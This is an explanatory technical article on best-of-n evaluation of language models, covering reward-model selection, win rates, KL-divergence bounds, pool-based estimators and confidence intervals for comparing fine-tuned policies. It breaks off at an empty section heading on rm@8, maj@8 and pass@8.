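# Best-of-n evaluation of fine-tuned language models: reward-model score, win rate and policy improvement

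## What is being compared when two models are evaluated with best-of-n?

Best-of-n evaluation compares language models on selected answers instead of single ones. For each test prompt, researchers draw n answers (commonly eight) from a model, score them automatically and keep the one with the highest score. They then measure the quality of the kept answers, usually as an average score or as the share of prompts on which one model's answer beats another's. The method can show how fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) has changed the range of answers the model produces. The term also covers experiments with other purposes, such as testing the scorer.

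### Policies and fine-tuning

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally by drawing each token at random from a probability distribution, so repeated runs can give different answers to the same prompt. The model thus defines a probability π(y|x) for every response y to a prompt x. Researchers call this distribution over responses a policy. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, and the reference policy is the model before the fine-tuning under study.

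Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses, often written by people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then adjusts the policy so that its responses earn higher rewards. RLHF usually penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy, because a policy that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses of the reward model without producing better responses (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the same kind of paired choices without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference policy.

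Current models usually go through several of these stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), which has the same title as the survey, lists supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer.

### How a reward model learns from pairs

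A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built theirs from a language model already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, adding a final layer that outputs this number. Hired labellers read a post with two summaries and marked the better one. The team released 64,832 such comparisons.

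The Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, connects these choices to scores. If y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs. This loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the rejected one scores higher.

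The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues chose a zero by shifting the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 1.9 therefore means little unless it is compared with the same reward model's scores for other responses.

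The preferences need not come from people. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model for mathematics from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team sampled six responses to each problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the reward model to score correct responses above incorrect ones, with a loss of the same logistic form.

### One prompt, eight answers

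Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale faster in the refrigerator?" and a model generates eight answers, each independently and with the same settings. A reward model gives them these scores:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Best-of-8 keeps answer 5. A single-sample evaluation would have used answer 1, which scores 0.4, and the mean score of all eight answers is 0.45. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, answer 5's 1.5-point lead over answer 1 corresponds to an 82% chance that a labeller would prefer answer 5. A real evaluation repeats this over hundreds of prompts.

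Best-of-n draws y_1, …, y_n independently from π(·|x) and returns the response y_i with the largest r(x, y_i), in general notation that *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also uses. The choice depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all, or applying any other order-preserving transformation, leaves the selected response unchanged.

Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. Lambert distinguishes best-of-n from rejection sampling for this reason, since in rejection sampling developers then fine-tune the model on the selected answers. However, several early papers call best-of-n itself "rejection sampling".

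### Selector and evaluator

Answer 5 won because it had the highest reward-model score, but it may not be a good answer. A food chemist who read all eight might find answer 5 fluent and confident but wrong about what happens to the starch, and might think answer 3 is the best. In that case the reward model is the selector, the scorer that determines which answer is chosen, and the chemist is the evaluator, who judges the chosen answer.

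Many experiments use one scorer to select responses and another to evaluate them. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), each reward model under study selected one of eight responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and two other reward models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, scored the selections. Evaluation can be more reliable in mathematics, where problems often have reference answers. *From Correctness to Utility* (2026) used learned scorers to select a solution and counted it as correct only if its final answer matched the reference answer.

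Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so some evaluations use a reward model instead. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, and had people judge the main results. Its experiments on how performance scales instead used a "validation" reward model, trained on a separate part of the comparison data.

One reward model can also both select the responses and evaluate them. This takes the least compute, but it guarantees part of the measured gain. The highest of eight scores can never be lower than their mean, so best-of-8 would show a gain on the selector's own scale even if the scores were random. With an independent evaluator, random selection would yield no gain on average.

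### Four experiments with the same name

Researchers use "best-of-n evaluation" for at least four designs, which differ in what they vary and what they hold fixed.

| Comparison | Held fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tuned model's single sample against the reference policy's best of n | Ideally, the reward model used for training and for selection | Does training achieve as much as drawing more samples and selecting? |
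| Two models, both at best-of-8 | n, the selector and the prompts | Which model gives better answers when a selector can choose among several? |
| One model at several values of n | The model and the selector | How much does extra sampling buy? |
| One model with several reward models as selectors | The model, and ideally the sampled responses themselves | Which reward model selects best? |

Nakano and colleagues compared training with selection, starting from a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on human demonstrations. People preferred the answers of a model further trained by reinforcement learning to those of the starting model 58% of the time. They preferred the starting model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time. Both methods used the same reward model, so selection seems to have made better use of it than training did. But selection requires 64 attempts at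 every question, so it isn't necessarily the better choice overall.

Giving two models different numbers of samples can produce a misleading ranking. On the card for its reward model Qwen2-Math-RM-72B, Qwen points out that a 1.5-billion-parameter model reaches 79.9% on the MATH benchmark at best-of-8, ahead of a 7-billion-parameter model at 75.1%. The larger model's score comes from one greedy answer, which takes the most probable token at each step. At best-of-8 the larger model reaches 83.3%, according to the results in Yang and colleagues' report. The card's comparison fairly shows what the reward model adds, but it is weak evidence of which policy is better.

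Giving both models eight samples removes that imbalance. Yang and colleagues report such figures for two generations of their 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven English-language benchmarks. From the older generation to the newer, accuracy rises from 58.5% to 62.9% (4.4 points) with one greedy answer per question, and from 66.2% to 68.9% (2.7 points) when a reward model selects from eight. However, each generation had its own reward model, and the later report gives the same best-of-8 result on MATH for the older 1.5-billion-parameter model as the older reward model's card. The older reward model therefore probably selected the older policies' answers, in which case the 2.7-point gain reflects a change of selector as well as a change of policy.

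Matching the sample count can also change the conclusion about a training method. Nakano and colleagues found that a model trained with reinforcement learning did slightly better than one trained on demonstrations when each gave a single answer, but not when both used best-of-n.

Varying n for one model helps determine how much computation to spend on each answer. Nakano and colleagues tried different numbers of samples with models of different sizes and concluded that some selection is generally an efficient use of computation, "but not too much". For their main evaluation they chose three efficient combinations: a 760-million-parameter model at best-of-4, a 13-billion-parameter model at best-of-16 and the 175-billion-parameter model at best-of-64. The right n depended on the model and on how much computation was available for each answer.

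When the policy stays fixed and only the selector changes, best-of-n compares reward models. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight solutions per problem from a single Qwen model and applied process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as the whole. The three in their preliminary trials selected correct answers on 64.4% to 65.5% of problems, averaged across seven benchmarks. Choosing the most frequent of the eight answers, without a reward model, gave 66.2%. At least one of the eight was correct on 74.7% of problems, so the selectors often missed a correct answer. These percentages don't measure whether fine-tuning improved the policy, although a comparison of policies would report its results in the same form.

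### From summaries to best-of-8

In their 2020 work on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n mainly to test scorers. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from one 1.3-billion-parameter model and selected among them using either a reward model or ROUGE, an older measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Human judges assessed the selected summaries. Human preference peaked after fewer samples, and at a much lower level, when ROUGE made the selection. The team described best-of-n as an inefficient way to optimise a score, but valued it because it is simple and unaffected by the scale of the scores. They also compared it briefly with reinforcement learning.

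A year later, WebGPT included selection in the finished system, and its best version combined supervised fine-tuning with best-of-64. Researchers also continued to use best-of-n as a test. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) ran it at eight values of n from 2 to 256, on the grounds that it separates the quality of a reward model from the behaviour of the reinforcement learning algorithm that would otherwise optimise against it.

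Eight became a familiar value of n through work on mathematics. In 2024, Qwen announced its Qwen2-Math models with three results for each: the accuracy of one greedy answer, of the majority answer among eight (maj@8), and of the answer a reward model picks from eight (rm@8). Yang and colleagues reported the same three results for the next generation, and *AceMath* (2024), from outside the Qwen team, also adopted rm@8. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) compares reward models at best-of-8 on fixed policies of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Eight samples are also common in evaluations without a selector. *Residual Advantage* (2026) draws eight completions per problem and reports their average accuracy and pass@8, the share of problems that at least one completion solves.

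Zhang and colleagues say they chose eight because they were following Yang and colleagues. Eight is best understood as a convention and a compromise on compute. A larger n raises the expected score of the selected answer, but each additional sample has to be generated and scored for every prompt and every model compared. Eight samples give a selector a real choice with an eighth of the generation compute of best-of-64.

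## How does taking the best of n samples change a model's output?

Best-of-n does not change a model's weights, but its answers follow a different distribution from the model's single samples. It therefore acts as a new policy, π⁽ⁿ⁾, whose probabilities depend on the original policy, the selector's ranking and n. In the mathematics below, the reference policy, π_ref, is the model that generates the samples, and the selector is also the evaluator, so one response beats another if the selector scores it higher.

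### The distribution of selected responses

Take a prompt x and one possible response y. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample from the reference policy scores at or below y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly below y. The selected response has the highest score of the n, so it scores at or below y only if all n samples do. Because the samples are independent, this happens with probability F(y)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, the selected response scores strictly below y with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The difference is the probability of selecting y itself:

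$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for a model with finitely many responses, each with a different score. If several responses share a score, the formula gives the probability that the selected response is one of them.

Suppose a model gives a poor answer 30% of the time, a fair one 60% of the time and a good one 10% of the time. F is 0.3 for the poor answer, 0.9 for the fair one and 1 for the good one. Best-of-8 returns the good answer with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, and the fair answer with probability 43%. It returns the poor answer only if all eight samples are poor, which happens less than once in 10,000 attempts.

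Most prompts allow a vast number of responses, each very unlikely, so it is easier to describe a response by its percentile u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score below it. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) treats scores as continuous and shows that best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by n·uⁿ⁻¹. At n = 8, the very best responses become eight times as likely, while a median response becomes one-sixteenth as likely. Responses near the 74th percentile keep about the same probability.

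Taking the best of n samples can make a response at most n times as likely, because the selector can only choose a response that appears among the samples. If a model gives a particular excellent answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-8 will return it at most eight times in 10,000, however highly the selector scores it.

### Why only the ranking matters

F and F⁻ depend only on the order of the scores, so any order-preserving transformation of the scores leaves π⁽ⁿ⁾ unchanged. The transformation can differ from prompt to prompt, because the selector only compares responses to the same prompt.

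Unlike best-of-n, RLHF depends on the scale of the reward. The optimal policy under its standard objective multiplies each reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Doubling every reward would push that policy further from the reference, but it would not change which responses best-of-n selects. The average score of the selected responses does depend on the scale, and pairwise preferences alone cannot determine that scale, so Gui and colleagues prefer win rates.

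### The win rate against a single sample

A symmetry argument gives the win rate of the selected response against one fresh sample from the same policy. Generate n + 1 responses, let best-of-n choose among the first n, and keep the last as the opponent. All n + 1 come from the same distribution, so if there are no ties, each is equally likely to have the highest score. The opponent has it with probability 1/(n + 1). Otherwise the highest-scoring response is among the first n, and best-of-n selects it and wins. The win rate is therefore

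$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

which is 8/9, or about 0.889, at n = 8.

This argument holds regardless of the selector's quality, so best-of-8 would win eight times out of nine even with random scores, as long as the same scores decided the winner. A different evaluator can give a much lower win rate. The formula gives 98.5% for best-of-64, but people in Nakano and colleagues' WebGPT experiment preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single answer 68% of the time.

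When scores can tie, n/(n + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate of best-of-n. Suppose the opponent shares the top score with k of the n samples. If a random draw among the k + 1 tied outputs decided the winner, the symmetry argument would still hold, and best-of-n would win with probability k/(k + 1). The usual convention counts a tie as half a win. This equals k/(k + 1) when k = 1 and is smaller when k > 1, so the convention can only lower the win rate.

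Beirami and colleagues proved the bound and showed that the shortfall is at most (n − 1)/2 times the sum of the squared response probabilities. If no response has a probability above 0.1%, the win rate at n = 8 is within 0.35 percentage points of 8/9. Ties matter more when answers are short, because a model often repeats them word for word, and when the scorer only marks answers right or wrong. With such a scorer, the limit on the shortfall still holds if all responses with the same mark are counted as one response.

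### The distance from the original policy

KL divergence measures how far selection moves the policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{(n)}}\left[\log \frac{\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Selection changes the probability of each response by some factor, and the divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it is measured in nats if the logarithms are natural.

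If scores are continuous, the divergence takes a few lines to work out. A response at percentile u becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u over the selected responses. The percentile of a selected response behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, for which log u averages −1/n. This gives

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

At n = 8 the expression equals 2.08 − 0.875, or 1.20 nats.

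For several years researchers treated this expression as exact. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used it to calculate that their best-of-8 policies were 1.2 nats from the supervised model and a best-of-512 policy was 5.2 nats away. In 2022 OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gave it as exact for distributions with no point masses (single outcomes with positive probability). Language models don't meet that condition, because they generate discrete text and each response they can produce has positive probability. Later papers used the formula without the condition. For example, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) estimates the divergence of fine-tuned models from 2,000 sampled texts but takes the 3.17 nats for best-of-64 directly from the formula.

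Beirami and colleagues showed that the expression is only an upper bound. Their proof can be pictured as a line from 0 to 1 on which the possible responses lie in order of score, each covering a length equal to its reference probability. A response y covers the stretch from a = F⁻(y) to b = F(y). Its contribution to the true divergence is the left-hand side below, and the formula's allowance for the same stretch is the right-hand side:

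$$(b^n - a^n)\log\frac{b^n - a^n}{b-a} \;\le\; \int_a^b n v^{n-1}\log\left(n v^{n-1}\right)dv.$$

The integral treats every point on the stretch as a separate response, so it includes a shift of probability from the lower end of the stretch to the upper end, even though all those points stand for the same text. The integrals over all the stretches add up to an integral from 0 to 1, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The bound holds for every prompt, so it also holds for an average over prompts.

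*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound for a wider class of rewards. The proof starts with exponential random variables, for which the divergence between the largest of n and a single one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. It then converts these variables into scores and the scores into responses. By the data processing inequality, neither step can increase the divergence. The bound becomes an equality if every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously, which requires infinitely many responses.

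For long answers, the correction is often negligible. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the sum of the squared response probabilities. At n = 8, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats if no response has a probability above about 1 in 11,000. A model writing several paragraphs will usually meet this condition, but a model answering a short factual question may not. The team tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on "What is the capital of France?", scoring each response by its log-likelihood, and found that the formula was a poor approximation even at n of about 20.

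For such cases the team proposed an estimator that uses ε, the reference policy's probability of the response that best-of-n selected. If s = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ is the chance that this response appears at least once among n samples, the estimator is

$$s\log\frac{s}{\varepsilon} + (1-s)\left[\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} + (n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\right].$$

The first term treats the selected response as the best one possible, and the second applies the continuous formula to everything below it. The estimator's average over selections never exceeds the old formula. The team conjectures that this average is also never below the true divergence. They have not proved it, but tens of thousands of randomly generated cases support it.

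### Two equally likely answers

Beirami and colleagues' simplest example shows how large the error can be. A model gives two answers with equal probability, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1. A mathematics problem that a model solves half the time is such a case, if a perfect checker selects the answer.

Best-of-8 returns the wrong answer only if all eight samples are wrong, which has probability 1/256. The true divergence is

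$$\frac{255}{256}\log\frac{255/256}{1/2} + \frac{1}{256}\log\frac{1/256}{1/2} \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}.$$

The formula gives 1.20 nats, nearly twice the proposed estimator's 0.67. Selection can at most double the probability of the correct answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value increases without limit as n grows, so its error grows too.

The win rate is also well below its bound. A correct answer beats a fresh sample when the sample is wrong, which is half the time, and ties with it otherwise. With a tie counted as half a win, a correct answer has a win rate of 0.75. A wrong answer never wins and ties half the time, so its win rate is 0.25. Best-of-8 is correct with probability 255/256, or 99.6% of the time, which gives an overall win rate of 0.748, compared with the bound of 0.889. If every tie counted as a full win for best-of-8, the same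 answers would have a win rate of 0.998.

### Diminishing returns

With continuous scores, the win rate and the KL divergence depend only on n. The gain in average score also depends on how the scores are distributed. The table gives this gain in standard deviations of a policy's scores for a given prompt, assuming those scores follow a normal distribution.

| n | Expected gain in score (standard deviations) | Win rate against one sample | KL bound (nats) |
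|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.889 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.941 | 1.84 |

The scores of the eight answers about stale bread had a standard deviation of 0.93 points, and the highest was 1.55 standard deviations above the mean, close to the expected 1.42. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, so a policy whose answers vary more in score gains more points from the same n.

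Each additional sample raises the expected score by less than the one before. Going from one sample to four raises it by 1.03 standard deviations, an average of 0.34 per extra sample. The next four samples add an average of 0.10 each, and the eight after that add 0.04 each. Going from best-of-8 to best-of-16 doubles the compute but raises the win rate by only five percentage points.

The divergence also grows slowly, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 nats with each doubling of n beyond eight. OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. OpenAI calculated that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach the same divergence, so best-of-8 changes the model's output only mildly by comparison.

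Real scores need not be normal, and a long upper tail would make the gain larger. Mroueh proved a limit for scores whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

$$\text{gain in average score} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

At 1.20 nats the limit is 1.55σ, so best-of-8 achieves about 92% of it when scores are normal. At that distance from the reference policy, the limit depends only on how the reference policy's scores are distributed, so it applies to every policy, including fine-tuned ones, regardless of the training algorithm.

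### The trade-off between win rate and KL

Developers usually want better responses without side effects on the rest of a model's behaviour, and they often use a low KL divergence as a proxy for this. Gui and colleagues derived the policy with the highest win rate at a given divergence. It multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by a factor proportional to e^{cu}, where the constant c sets the divergence. Best-of-n uses a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹ instead and performs almost as well. The largest difference in win rate, at n = 2, is less than one percentage point. At n = 8, the calculated win rates are 0.890 for the optimal policy and 0.889 for best-of-n.

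The result assumes that scores are continuous and that each response has its own score. Gui and colleagues argue that this simplification is mild because a prompt has so many possible responses that each has a very low probability. The argument is weaker for short answers, but Beirami and colleagues computed the trade-off for a model with only three possible responses and still found best-of-n very close to the optimum.

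The near-optimality of best-of-n also depends on measuring by win rate. If scores are normally distributed and the aim is the highest average score at 1.20 nats, the best choice is the policy that RLHF aims for, which raises the average by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 1.42 for best-of-8. But its win rate against the reference policy is 0.864, compared with 0.889 for best-of-8. Best-of-n does relatively well on win rate because it selects by rank, whereas RLHF gives extra weight to responses that win by a wide margin.

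Best-of-n's KL advantage over reinforcement learning has some experimental support. Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods reached the same average reward, human labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from the supervised model. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text, best-of-n becomes equivalent to KL-constrained reinforcement learning in the limit, which gives a theoretical reason to expect it to perform well. In numerical tests on random distributions with more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence between the two solutions stayed within 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000.

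Best-of-n uses compute less efficiently than threshold sampling, which keeps sampling until a response passes a fixed score. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, threshold sampling can match best-of-8's win rate of 0.889 with an average of 4.5 samples per prompt, but it moves the policy 1.50 nats from the original model, compared with 1.20 for best-of-8. At 1.20 nats, threshold sampling has a win rate of 0.85.

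A policy's behaviour can change noticeably even when its divergence is low. Gui and colleagues found large differences in response length that their KL estimates did not reflect. Some models fine-tuned with DPO or a related method needed to nearly double their average response length to reach win rates similar to those of a model trained to imitate best-of-8.

The most important assumption is that the selector's score measures true quality. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) points out that the near-optimality results rely on this assumption, but real systems use a learned reward model that only approximates true quality. With such a selector, best-of-8 still wins eight times out of nine by the selector's scores, but there is no guaranteed minimum for how often a person would prefer its answers.

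## How is a best-of-8 comparison carried out?

A best-of-8 comparison of two policies starts with prompts that were not used to train either the policies or the selector. Near-copies of these prompts need to be removed from the training data, as well as exact copies. Yang and colleagues dropped any training problem that shared a run of 13 words with a test problem and also matched it closely overall, and they applied this filter to the reward model's data as well as the policies'. For example, they removed a problem about the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8, because a test problem was the same except that it divided by 9.

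Both policies answer the same prompts with the same instructions, worked examples, temperature (which controls how random the sampling is) and limit on response length. Each policy generates M independent responses per prompt, where M is at least eight. The same selector scores all the responses from both policies, and an evaluator judges the selected responses, for example by checking the final answer against a key. Averaging over prompts gives one figure per policy. For a win rate, the evaluator instead compares the two policies' selected responses on each prompt.

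A language-model judge can give different scores to the same response when it scores it twice. If one set of scores is used both to select the best response and to evaluate it, the winner will often be a response that the judge happened to overrate. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) scores each response several times, selects using all but one of the scores, evaluates with the remaining one, and repeats this with each score held out in turn. This removes the effect of lucky scores, but not of the judge's consistent errors.

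### Estimating best-of-n from a larger pool

The simplest design generates exactly eight responses per prompt and evaluates the winner. This is wasteful because eight responses yield only one judgement, and another eight might have produced a much better or worse winner. Nakano and colleagues instead generated a larger pool and averaged the result over every set of n responses from it.

This average is easy to compute. Sort the pool by selector score from lowest (i = 1) to highest (i = M), and assume there are no ties. Response i wins a set of n only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it, so it wins C(i−1, n−1) of the C(M, n) possible sets. If v_i is the evaluator's mark for response i, the estimate for the prompt is

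$$\hat V_n = \sum_{i=n}^{M} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}}\, v_i.$$

With M = 4 and n = 2, there are six possible pairs. The lowest-scoring response wins none of them, the second-lowest wins one, the third-lowest wins two and the highest wins three, so the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the evaluator's marks in the same order are 3, 5, 8 and 6, the best-of-2 estimate is (5 + 16 + 18)/6 = 6.5.

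The estimator is unbiased because any n responses from the pool are n independent samples. The winner of each set therefore has the same expected score as a response chosen by best-of-n sampling, and so does the average over all sets.

A pool of 64 contains about 4.4 billion sets of eight, but these sets overlap heavily, so averaging over them improves precision much less than averaging over that many independent sets would. If the evaluator's marks had the same spread at every rank and no relation to the selector's scores, the estimate would be as precise as an average of 14 independent marks. Splitting the 64 responses into eight separate groups would give eight independent marks. With a pool of only eight, the estimator puts all the weight on the top response and has no advantage over the simple design.

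The disadvantage is that the evaluator has to judge more responses. At M = 64 and n = 8, 57 responses per prompt have a positive weight. Judging them all is easy with an answer key or a second reward model but expensive with human evaluators, so one winner per prompt may be the only affordable design for a human evaluation.

The same pool also gives an estimate for every n up to M, with no new responses or judgements. For the pool of four:

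| n | Weights, from lowest to highest selector score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 6.0 |

The estimate falls at n = 4 because the response the selector scores highest is not the one the evaluator scores highest. At n = M, the estimate depends on a single response per prompt, so M should be well above the largest n of interest. The estimates for different n also share responses, so an unusual pool can shift the whole curve.

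*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces such curves for three models, using 512 stored responses to each of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics dataset. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applies the estimator to questions about images, with 64 responses per question, a reward model as the selector and GPT-4o as the evaluator.

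For large pools the binomial coefficients become enormous. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025), which proves the estimator unbiased for the case where one reward both selects and evaluates, avoids them by cancelling factors. In the notation used here, the weight of response i becomes

$$\frac{n}{M-n+1}\prod_{j=1}^{n-1}\frac{i-j}{M-j+1}.$$

### Ties and duplicate answers

Different responses with the same score should share their weights equally. Otherwise the result depends on how the sorting program happens to order them.

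Copies of the same text are a separate matter. They receive the same mark, so it makes no difference which copy wins, but they must stay in the pool. Suppose that L responses in the pool score below a given text and E score at or below it, counting its own copies. If no other text has the same score, Schweisthal and colleagues give the text a total weight of

$$\frac{\binom{E}{n}-\binom{L}{n}}{\binom{M}{n}}.$$

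If the top two responses in the pool of four are identical, their text is the best response in five of the six possible pairs, so its weight is 5/6. Deleting one copy would leave three responses and reduce the weight to 2/3. The estimate would then describe a model that never repeats itself instead of the policy being tested. The comparison should account for repetition because a policy that often gives the same answer has less to gain from eight attempts, and fine-tuning can make repetition more common.

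### Confidence intervals

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the test questions as a random sample from a much larger population. Under this assumption, an evaluation with 500 prompts and 64 responses to each has 32,000 responses but only 500 independent observations, because responses to the same prompt share its difficulty. Treating all 32,000 as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

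To compare two policies, calculate the best-of-8 estimate for each policy on each prompt and take the difference. With P prompts, a mean difference d̄ and a standard deviation of the differences s_d, the 95% confidence interval is

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{P}}.$$

Pairing results by prompt tends to narrow the interval for the difference between two policies, because policies tend to fail on the same prompts. Suppose policy A's selected answers are correct on 70% of 500 prompts and policy B's on 73%. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 8.6 percentage points. Suppose also that only B is correct on 7% of the prompts, only A is correct on 4%, and both are right or both are wrong on the rest. The paired interval, which takes into account which prompts each policy got right, runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points and narrowly excludes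 zero.

A larger pool reduces only part of the uncertainty. If the evaluation averages K independent results per prompt, the variance of a policy's mean score is

$$\frac{1}{P}\left(\text{variance between prompts} + \frac{\text{average variance within a prompt}}{K}\right).$$

In Miller's worked example, answers are either right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Averaging two answers per question cuts the variance by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. Adding more answers can't cut it by more than two thirds, so any further reduction requires more questions.

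Extra samples can still be worthwhile. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that in paired comparisons, the noise from generating different answers was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of single answers can detect a difference of about 11 percentage points between typical pairs of models. Pairing alone or averaging several answers per problem alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

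Some benchmarks contain groups of related prompts. MGSM, for example, poses the same math problems in several languages, so its 2,500 questions form only 250 groups. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error for an Anthropic model rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. To compare more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which is equivalent to the paired test for two models.

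### Temperature and length limits

Best-of-8 depends on the eight responses being different. At a temperature of zero (greedy decoding), they would be essentially identical, and selecting among them would achieve nothing. Raising the temperature makes the responses more varied but eventually makes each one worse.

*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) reports that the best sampling temperature was lowest for pretrained models, higher for models fine-tuned to follow instructions and highest for models fine-tuned on the task itself. The best temperature also tended to be lower with fewer samples. Sampling both policies at the same temperature can therefore bias the comparison, since a low temperature may favour the reference policy and a high one the fine-tuned policy.

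One reasonable design uses the same temperature for both policies and repeats the comparison at several values. Another tunes each policy's temperature on prompts outside the test set, to compare the policies at their best. Tuning only one policy would be unfair, and so would choosing either temperature on the test prompts. The tuning should use n = 8, since the best temperature for one answer may not be the best for eight. Varying the temperature within a set of eight probably helps little. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that for pass@K, the chance that at least one of K answers is correct, mixing temperatures usually brings only a modest gain over a single temperature tuned to K.

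Lowering the temperature just to make results less noisy is also a mistake, because it changes what the evaluation measures. Miller gives the example of a set of true/false questions where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across the questions. The same model's expected score is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero.

Length limits can also distort the comparison. A mathematical solution that reaches the limit before stating its final answer usually counts as wrong, so a tight limit penalises the policy that writes longer solutions. The policy itself causes some of these failures. *AceMath* reports, for example, that Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct occasionally repeated the same text until it reached the maximum length.

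The length limit also affects single answers more than best-of-8. If it cuts off 10% of a policy's responses to every prompt, about one answer in ten is incomplete in a single-answer evaluation, but the selector in best-of-8 almost always has a complete response to choose. In practice, cut-offs are probably concentrated on hard prompts, where the selector may have few complete responses to choose from. Reporting how often each policy reaches the limit helps readers judge whether it affected the result.

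### rm@8, maj@8 and pass@8

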